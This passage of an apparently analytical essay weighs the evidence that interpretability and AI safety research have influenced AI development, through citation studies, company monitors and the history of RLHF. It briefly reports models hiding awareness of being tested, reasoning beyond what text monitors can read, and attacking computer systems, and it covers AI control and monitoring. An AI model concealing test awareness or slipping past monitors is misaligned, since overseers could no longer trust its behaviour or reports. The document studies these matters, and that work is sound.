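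The count of 22 could also be far too low. Collison and colleagues found that the flag missed 47% of influential citations. At that rate, if all 22 flags were right and each influenced paper had just one influential interpretability reference, about 42 of the 50 papers would have been influenced, and the flag would have missed 20 of them. Neither extreme is likely, and the error rates come from other samples, but the number of flags does little to narrow the range.

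There is also no comparison with other areas. A count of 22 would look like a strong result for interpretability if only 10 of the 50 papers had a flag for machine translation, but a weak one if 40 did. A finding also can't influence a paper written before it. One of the 50, on a question-answering dataset called HotpotQA, appeared in 2018, two years before the conferences had an interpretability track.

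The conclusion may still be right. Respondents saw interpretability research as least valuable for engineering large models, and creating a dataset or a larger model doesn't obviously require knowing how earlier models work inside. But these reasons make the conclusion plausible on their own, and the flag adds very little. Testing the conclusion properly would require asking the people who designed the work in the 50 papers, or looking at the drafts and experiments that preceded the papers.

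The graph also started from only two conferences. Researchers publish much of their work on models' internals at machine learning conferences, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and on company blogs. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore have missed influential work. The survey partly made up for this, because respondents could name anything they had read. One of the ideas the team singles out, the "residual stream", comes from a 2021 article that Elhage and colleagues published online, not at a conference. The idea is that a model's layers read from and write to a shared channel. People may use this idea every day without ever citing the article.

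### Understanding for its own sake

Several respondents rejected the premise that interpretability should be judged by its effect on NLP. "Without it, we're not doing science," one wrote, and another answered, "It's cool! That's enough for me." They also objected that the field defines usefulness and progress too narrowly, as better performance. Mosbach and colleagues sympathise and note that the emphasis on performance could change as qualities such as fairness and robustness become more important.

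This objection is about the purpose of interpretability, so evidence of uptake can't refute it. A finding could be true, interesting and worth the effort even if no engineer ever acted on it. But many researchers also justify interpretability by promising safer or more reliable models, and that promise depends on someone acting on the findings. Another respondent made the opposite criticism, that the survey covered only whether interpretability helps, when the same time and money might achieve more elsewhere. Even perfect evidence of uptake would not settle that, because it wouldn't show what researchers would have achieved with the projects they gave up.

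Many people who value the research also want it to be more useful. When asked what was missing, a quarter of those who answered wanted a more unified picture of how models work. The next most common complaints were that the research had little practical use, didn't improve models and didn't suggest what to do. The few who considered interpretability unimportant raised similar problems, and some thought a good model needed only scale and performance.

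### Actionability as a standard

Two of the team, Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva, joined ten others in proposing a remedy in the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026). They argue that the field has enough methods but lacks a shared standard for deciding whether those methods have succeeded. They call work actionable if its insights guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. By "actions" they mean human decisions "that would not have been taken otherwise", which is almost exactly the difference condition for uptake.

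They rate work on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers specify an action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions. *Validation* is how well anyone has tested whether the action helps. Under their proposed checklist, researchers would choose a problem and an audience, propose an action, try it themselves in a realistic setting, and compare the result with ordinary alternatives such as prompting or further training. An intervention should also work across different models and leave unrelated abilities intact. If the aim is to help users, researchers should test whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

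The comparison with alternatives is probably the most demanding requirement. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed interpretability methods at steering a language model's behaviour. Developers who adopt a steering method after reading about it have been influenced by the research, even if a carefully worded prompt would have worked better. The checklist mainly tests usefulness rather than influence, so a method could meet every requirement in its inventors' experiments and never affect another team's work.

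Research can also influence later work despite rating low on both of the position paper's scales. In 2021, Geva described certain model layers as key-value memories, which respond to patterns in the input by adding associated information. This account recommended no specific action, but it suggested where to look for a stored fact. Later researchers used the idea to develop *model editing*, which changes what a model has learned without retraining it in full.

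Orgad and colleagues present this and several other cases as successes. The table applies the conditions for uptake to three of them.

| Claimed influence | Access | Correspondence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key-value account led to model-editing methods | Yes | Yes, the methods use the account directly | Likely for how they edit, though researchers might have found another route |
| Induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer | Likely | Yes, the design supplies an ability that earlier models of its type lacked | Asserted, but not by Mamba's designers |
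| Influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a model, helped a team choose a robot's training data | Yes, the team applied them itself | Yes | Yes for which data it kept, but another filter might have worked too |

The Mamba case is the most important of these for the original complaint because it concerns the architecture of a language model. Induction heads are components that help a transformer learn from examples in its prompt. Orgad and colleagues say that the discovery of induction heads directly influenced how Mamba selects what to keep in memory, but this is a third party's description. Mamba's designers could have started from the discovery and looked for a way to reproduce the ability, or they could have noticed a weakness in this ability during their own tests and later found that induction heads explained it. Dated design notes could show which happened.

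Orgad and colleagues say that such successes are a small fraction of the literature. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who judged the work insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives, since conferences accept new methods without any demonstration of their use and may dismiss applications as mere engineering. Limited access is another obstacle, because most techniques need a model's weights and internal activity, which companies often keep private.

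The paper also cites the 2024 study for more than it found. Orgad and colleagues write that the study showed most citations "do not credit changes to training, architecture, or evaluation". Mosbach and colleagues reported background, method and result labels, none of which indicates whether a citation credits such a change. The stronger claim may be true, but testing it would require a new study in which someone reads the citations to check.

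*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2025) supports the narrower point that research on internals has trouble reaching outsiders. Calderon and Reichart used a language model to characterise thousands of interpretability papers from several research fields, and found that explanations of models' internal components were rarely used outside NLP. But this result only covers the use of one type of explanation, and a finding about internals could still reach other fields through a tool that hides the details.

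### Laboratories change course

Interpretability researchers give some of the clearest testimony about influence when they explain why they changed their own plans. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team now tries to solve problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress with experiments. The team had previously posted negative results on practical tasks for sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into simpler features, and these results may have influenced the change.

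The team's leader, Neel Nanda, named another influence in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk he gave the day after the announcement. He said that case studies had shaped his thinking about how to do interpretability, starting with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it) in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda knew the work, it resembles the team's new focus on safety problems in current models, and he says it influenced him, so this author label supports all three conditions. But the team had been changing direction over the previous year, so the case study may have strengthened a decision already under way. The influence also stayed within interpretability, while the complaint is about the field's effect on everyone else.

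By November 2026 there was enough work on safety applications for a survey of nearly 200 pages. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They cover model editing, steering and monitoring, and compare evidence from a model's internals with tests of its behaviour. They say it is not clear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss, and warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. Like the respondent in 2024, they also see a risk that interpretability takes research effort away from other safety work.

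The survey by Barez and colleagues is good evidence that methods exist for developers to adopt, but much weaker evidence that developers have adopted them, because a worked example in a survey shows what a method can do, not who relies on it. Its overview of methods includes representative works that were formally published and others that had no peer review, and marks which are which, so it covers some of the literature that a study of two conferences would miss.

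### Interpretability tools in production

The strongest recent evidence of practical use comes from Anthropic. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al.) described a way to translate a model's internal activity into text. One language model turns the activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The team trained both together and rewarded accurate reconstruction, so the description had to carry information about the original activity. The training didn't directly reward readable or true descriptions, but the team found that the descriptions became more informative as training continued.

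Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. It helped auditors diagnose unwanted behaviour and revealed cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. Access and correspondence are clear, since the people who built the tool took part in the audit and its output was part of the evidence. The tool also changed how the auditors investigated the model, but it is harder to say whether it changed their conclusions. They confirmed the findings with independent methods, which makes the findings more credible but also means the auditors might have reached some of them without the tool.

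Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the tool's effect more directly. They had AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Citation studies lack this kind of controlled comparison, although this one measures success on a benchmark and not the effect on a real release.

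Lindsey (3 December 2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate models' internal activity into text, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work, which proved difficult, towards research that could affect safety within 6 to 18 months.

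Lindsey gives a practical reason for the change. Developers have mostly monitored models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Monitoring a model's internal activity could catch what reading its text would miss. Anthropic has also investigated incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems, and Lindsey says such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

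These monitors meet the conditions for uptake better than anything in the 2024 study. Their builders had access to the research, the monitors incorporate the tools, and a monitor that reads internal activity could not exist without some method of interpreting it. Without these particular tools, Anthropic might have used simpler probes or relied entirely on the models' written reasoning, and either would have made its monitoring different. The evidence comes from the team that developed the tools, which has an interest in showing that they are useful, but a company is also in the best position to know what its own systems run.

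The monitors' effect on safety is a separate question. Anthropic could test it by running a monitor that reads internal activity alongside one that reads only text, then counting each monitor's false alarms and the real problems that only it catches. If the first monitor caught nothing extra, the research would still have changed how the company monitors its models, even though it hadn't helped the company detect more problems.

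The production monitors also don't vindicate the older literature that Mosbach and colleagues studied. That literature includes many kinds of analysis published up to 2023, while the monitors use a few recent tools from a company that can inspect its own models. Some of the older findings may have helped researchers develop those tools, but someone would have to trace that connection separately. A citation study could also easily miss the monitors, because a company can use its own research in production without publishing a paper that cites it.

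## The influence of AI safety research

Outsiders know about Anthropic's interpretability monitors only because the company chose to describe them. Much of the evidence about AI safety research, the wider field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, also depends on what companies choose to disclose. People also disagree about which work belongs to the field, so two careful studies of its influence could reach opposite conclusions by counting different papers.

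### Deciding what counts as safety research

Estimates of the field's size vary widely. In *The state of global AI safety research*, the Emerging Technology Observatory found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, classed 12% of 9,439 generative AI papers from eleven companies and universities as safety and reliability research. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, report nearly 50,000 safety papers among more than 250,000 on large language models in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, or about 20%. These shares cover different periods and kinds of AI, and different definitions of safety research probably also explain part of the gap.

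ETO's definition of AI safety research includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller assign such topics to a separate field, AI ethics, which focuses on present harms. They reserve "safety" for problems such as deceptive behaviour, robustness and the control of very capable systems. If developers adopted a tool for detecting gender bias, this would count as influence of safety research under ETO's definition but not under Roytburg and Miller's.

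Work that makes a model both safer and more useful is especially hard to classify as either safety research or product engineering. For example, training models on people's preferences between outputs began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots helpful. A study that excluded it as ordinary product engineering would omit the best-known candidate for practical influence from safety research.

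### What citation indexes miss

Safety researchers publish much of their work as blog posts, preprints and company reports. By one count, only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026 were about AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its overseers. An analysis of conference papers would therefore include very little work on AI control.

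Indexes also have gaps that are easy to overlook. Strauss and colleagues used OpenAlex, a large open database of publications, and found that it contained no papers from Anthropic. They collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites, but their data still left out the roughly 13,000 citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a direct forerunner of ChatGPT. Including them would have raised OpenAI's total by 73%, from 17,709 to about 30,700.

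Companies can also use a finding without publishing anything. An engineer who reads about a weakness in a safety test and fixes the company's own version may leave no public record. Strauss and colleagues report that companies increasingly keep their research internal, and that public output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They think companies have financial and legal reasons not to publicise problems with their products.

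Other incentives can produce citations without influence. A company may cite safety papers to reassure regulators and customers, and a researcher may cite them to show that a project has a worthy purpose. Roytburg and Miller mention critics who call it "safetywashing" to use benchmarks and simulated attacks in place of ethical standards. None of the studies described here measures how common citations for legitimacy are in safety research, and the motive would rarely be clear from the text alone.

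### What the counts show

ETO found that safety articles had 33 citations on average, compared with 16 for all AI articles. The difference shows that other researchers noticed the field, but it doesn't show who they were or how they used the research. A few highly cited papers can also raise an average a lot. If 99% of safety articles had 16 citations each, the other 1% would need about 1,700 each to bring the average to 33.

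Company papers have an even larger lead. Strauss and colleagues divided each paper's citations among institutions by each institution's share of the authors. Counted this way, generative AI papers from five companies averaged 78 citations, and those from six universities averaged 22. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the universities. Strauss and colleagues call these citations "impact", but a paper about a famous product will attract citations from people who study or merely mention that product.

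Chu and colleagues tried to explain why some safety benchmarks spread and others don't. They compared 31 benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same three problems: prompt injection, where hidden instructions hijack a model; jailbreaks, where users get around its safeguards; and hallucination, where it makes things up. Nobody keeps a central record of which benchmarks researchers run, so the team estimated adoption from citations and GitHub stars (bookmarks on a code-sharing site).

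The two substitute measures, stars and citations, differed. Benchmark papers tended to have more stars than the other papers but not significantly more citations, and across the benchmarks, the rate of gaining stars had a correlation of only 0.47 with the rate of gaining citations. Somebody may star a benchmark because they plan to try the code, or cite it because they needed an example of a benchmark.

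The team also spent more than 220 hours trying to run the code. They could run 39% of the benchmarks as released and another 29% after making changes. Benchmarks with runnable code gained citations faster than those without accessible code, but neither code quality nor update frequency was significantly related to citations. The prominence of a benchmark's best-known author was a much better predictor. That author's h-index, a measure based on career citations, had a correlation of 0.71 with the rate at which the benchmark gained citations.

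This pattern would arise if researchers picked benchmarks by reputation, but also if prominent researchers made more useful ones. Chu and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations. Runnable code is a plausible cause of real use, because a team can't easily test its model with code that doesn't work. But running a standard benchmark, like running a baseline, isn't uptake by itself.

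Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead of citations, because they consider citations a noisy sign of how researchers receive each other's work. They examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between them.

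The division is probably real, since it was much stronger than in networks with shuffled labels. But the exact figure is puzzling, because Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, yet they class 51% of the authors in the network as mixed. Co-authorship is also a poor measure of uptake, because a developer can read a paper and change a model without meeting its authors. The study left out preprints and most company reports, so it can't show whether either field influenced the people who build models.

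### Influence in the other direction

A 2026 analysis posted on LessWrong examined how much safety research depends on frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time. It concerns the influence of AI development on safety research, whereas the citation counts are meant to measure influence in the opposite direction. Some AI companies say they must build frontier models to do good safety research, while critics reply that weaker models are enough.

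The analysis covered 521 safety papers and posts, mostly from 2023 to 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol could score 477 of them on a four-point scale. It judged that 13 (2.7%) needed a frontier model for their central result, and that stronger models had helped with another 157 (32.9%) without being necessary. Among the 96 most cited works, seven (7.3%) needed a frontier model.

These scores need much better validation. Researchers normally report which models they used, but seldom what they would have found with weaker ones, so the scores rely on a model's guesses about the latter. The analyst checked only ten scores by hand, agreeing exactly with five and differing by one point on the other five. With so small a sample, the true rate of exact agreement could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. None of the ten scores involved the "frontier-dependent" category, so the accuracy of the main result is unknown.

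The analyst also rescored 100 papers with instructions that leaned towards one side of the debate or the other. The frontier-dependent share stayed between 0% and 5%, which suggests that the model consistently gives few papers this label, but doesn't show that it labels them correctly. A proper test would ask the papers' authors whether their work depended on frontier models, and would include many works the model had scored as frontier-dependent. It would still miss unpublished research inside companies, where such dependence is probably most common.

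### Learning from human preferences

A single well-documented case can show more than these counts. Reinforcement learning trains a program to maximise a reward, which normally requires a formula that scores its behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human judgments. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a program playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and chose the better clip. A neural network learned to assign each clip a reward, *r*, that would predict these choices:

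probability that people prefer A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A's reward was one point higher than B's, the network predicted that people would choose A 73% of the time. The program then trained to maximize the predicted reward. People had to judge less than 1% of its interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The idea didn't originate in safety research. Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm takes the "same basic approach" as papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that they collected comparisons much as Wilson and colleagues had in 2012. Lambert, who teaches a course on the method, traces it to TAMER, a 2008 system that learned from people's scores of its actions. The main contribution of Christiano and colleagues in 2017 was to make the approach work with modern neural networks and on much harder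 tasks.

The 2017 paper also cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, but only alongside two other works as examples of concern about AI systems with the wrong objectives. Roytburg and Miller credit that agenda with giving rise to research on alignment, control and interpretability. Its role in learning from preferences, at least, is doubtful. In his online post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano says he first wrote about the topic in 2015, before the agenda appeared. But he says that Dario Amodei, the agenda's first author and then his manager, persuaded him to use real people instead of simulated feedback. So Amodei influenced the project's design, though nothing suggests that the agenda did.

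### From games to chatbots

The method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reached language models through a series of OpenAI papers. The table summarises the evidence for each link.

| Link | What the later work says | Shared authors | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games (2017) to language (2019) | It follows the 2017 paper in asking people to choose between outputs | 3 of the later paper's 8 | One long-term plan produced both papers |
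| Language (2019) to summaries (2020) | Its approach is similar, with changes to fix a reported problem | 6 of 9 | The team already knew of the problem from its own work |
| Summaries (2020) to InstructGPT (2022) | Its methodology follows the 2019 and 2020 papers | 4 of 20 | Training on example answers might have been enough |
| InstructGPT (2022) to current training | A textbook presents the method as a foundation of the field | Not needed for adoption | Newer methods drop parts of the original |

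In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise texts. People chose the best of four outputs, a step that the paper credits to the 2017 work. According to a footnote, early experiments had found people inconsistent when they gave numerical scores, so the team also had its own reason to use comparisons. The 2017 work therefore explains only part of the design, which also includes a penalty, taken from Jaques and colleagues, that stops the model from drifting too far from ordinary language.

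The 2017 and 2019 papers share authors, so the later team certainly had access to the earlier work, but the overlap also makes it harder to tell whether the earlier paper made a difference. According to Christiano's post, he had planned a language version in 2017 and tried a prototype that year, so both papers could be products of that plan. But he also calls the first project "surprisingly successful" and says that most machine-learning researchers he had spoken to before 2017 thought such training was impractical. If the first project had failed, the team might well have given up or waited.

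The next link is a very clear case of uptake. Ziegler and colleagues found that their labellers disagreed with them about what makes a good summary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) quotes this finding and describes two changes made to improve the data. The researchers collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously during training, and they trained the labellers closely, answering their questions in a chat room and monitoring their agreement with researchers. The finding is specific, the researchers knew it beforehand, and they give it as the reason for changing the design. However, six of them had worked on the earlier paper, so they would have known about the problem even if it had never been published.

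The same paper shows that a citation's wording can be a poor guide to the cited work's importance. Christiano led the team, but the main text mentions his 2017 paper only as part of "a related line of research" on simulated environments. A function classifier would probably label this citation as background, and a reader might call it perfunctory. Direct credit goes to Ziegler and colleagues and to Böhm and colleagues, an outside group that also trained a summarisation model on human ratings in 2019.

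In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. They first trained the model on answers written by people, then trained a reward model on people's rankings of its outputs, and finally used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. In 85% of comparisons, people preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's. They also preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

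There is also some evidence about what OpenAI would have done otherwise. Earlier InstructGPT models, already available to customers, had learned only from the written answers. In tests against a model trained that way, people preferred the version with reinforcement learning 73% of the time. Two models trained on public collections of tasks with instructions, the main rival approach, won only 27% and 30% of their comparisons with the same model. Preference training thus improved the product, at least in the developers' own tests, though a better set of written answers might have narrowed the gap.

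The link to current practice is broader and less exact. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still treats training a reward model as a core stage and calls RLHF an "important technical and storytelling tool". The publisher, Manning, says the book presents RLHF as a foundation of modern post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product, but also describes a shift to newer methods. Direct preference optimisation still learns from human comparisons but drops the separate reward model, a central component of RLHF. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and needs no human preferences. A developer that relied mainly on verifiable rewards would be using much less of what the 2017 paper introduced.

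### Whether others would have done it anyway

Christiano himself gives safety research only modest credit. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argues that someone would eventually have developed RLHF, and that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if its makers had trained it on good example conversations instead. He adds that John Schulman's team, which he believes built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have used RLHF or found something equally good.

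A critic in the comments disagreed, saying that the only other laboratory focused on AI capabilities to have built its own system for such training was Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI. He added that Schulman also cared about safety, so his team's work did not clearly show what would have happened without safety research. He also thought example conversations would have been a poor substitute, because they are harder to produce and give developers less control.

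Many people in AI safety fear that RLHF sped up the race to build powerful AI by making chatbots profitable. Christiano was defending his work against that charge, so he had a reason to play down its influence rather than exaggerate it, as authors are usually suspected of doing. The critic pressing the charge had a reason to emphasize that influence. Both were also arguing about the commercial effect of RLHF, which is a different question from whether later developers adopted the method.

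The independent work by Böhm and colleagues suggests that a similar method for language was already within reach in 2019. But someone would have to check whether that group drew on the 2017 paper before concluding that safety research was unnecessary. The group also used only 2,500 human-rated summaries, while Stiennon and colleagues collected more than 64,000 comparisons. Safety researchers most plausibly gave the method a head start, perhaps of a few years, and influenced its form. There is much better evidence that OpenAI's papers built on one another than that today's chatbots would lack preference training without safety research.

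### Reading system cards and technical reports

Companies often publish a *system card* with a new model, describing its risks and the tests they ran. These cards can reveal uses of safety research that no citation index would record. They are most informative when they name a method, the stage at which the company used it and a decision that followed. For example, if a card reports that a probe found hidden refusals and that the company retrained the model before release, that is good evidence of access and correspondence, and some evidence that the probe made a difference. A card that merely lists "interpretability" among the company's safety measures is very little evidence of influence.

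The omissions are harder to interpret. Strauss and colleagues say that model cards give only limited, high-level information, and that system cards mention the risk of models persuading people without describing safeguards against it. When a card describes no safeguard, the company may not have one, or may have kept it secret to protect the product or to avoid helping attackers. Companies also rarely need to explain in a card where an idea came from. A detailed research paper such as the one on InstructGPT is much better evidence of an idea's origin, because it names its sources and describes the alternatives the researchers tested.

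Public ratings give companies a further reason to mention safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its transparency and technical research, and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its work with outside testers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, news reports and the companies' own disclosures. The index credited companies for including interpretability research and for monitoring models' written reasoning.

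Disclosure can improve a company's grade whether or not the research changed its models, though this doesn't show that the leading companies exaggerate. Four companies didn't answer the institute's survey, and three of them (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) received failing grades. Those three may have done less safety work or disclosed less of it, and a researcher who used such disclosures to measure uptake would have trouble telling which.

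### What a credible study would combine

A better study would randomly sample findings from conference papers, preprints, blog posts and company reports, rather than start from famous papers. Researchers would write down in advance what kind of later decision each finding could have changed, and would report results for both a narrow and a broad definition of safety. The sample should include negative results and obscure findings, because a study limited to successes like RLHF couldn't estimate how often safety research has any effect.

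For each finding, the researchers would look for teams that might have used it, including teams that never cited it. They would ask the people who designed the later system what had influenced a particular choice before mentioning the finding, which would make people less likely to agree out of politeness. The researchers would also ask what the team would have done otherwise, and check the answers by process tracing.

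Companies would have to share some private documents for this to work. Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders graded access to data about deployed AI systems, with limited samples for academics and fuller access for accredited auditors bound by confidentiality. The same arrangement could cover records of design decisions. The study should report which companies refused and not apply its results to them.

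A study of safety research's influence would need a comparison group of findings from outside safety, such as translation or training efficiency, matched by year, type of result and place of publication. Interviewers would ask the same questions about both groups, and the people judging the evidence would not know which group a finding came from, as far as the subject allowed. If researchers used a program to find likely cases of influence, they would have to measure its errors separately in each field.

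Suppose that 10% of findings in one group and 20% in the other had changed a later team's choice. Researchers would need about 200 findings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each finding required one interview and 15% of the people contacted agreed, as in the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, researchers would have to contact more than 1,300 people per group. That is a large project, but it is much smaller than several of the citation studies in this field, and it would study decisions instead of references.
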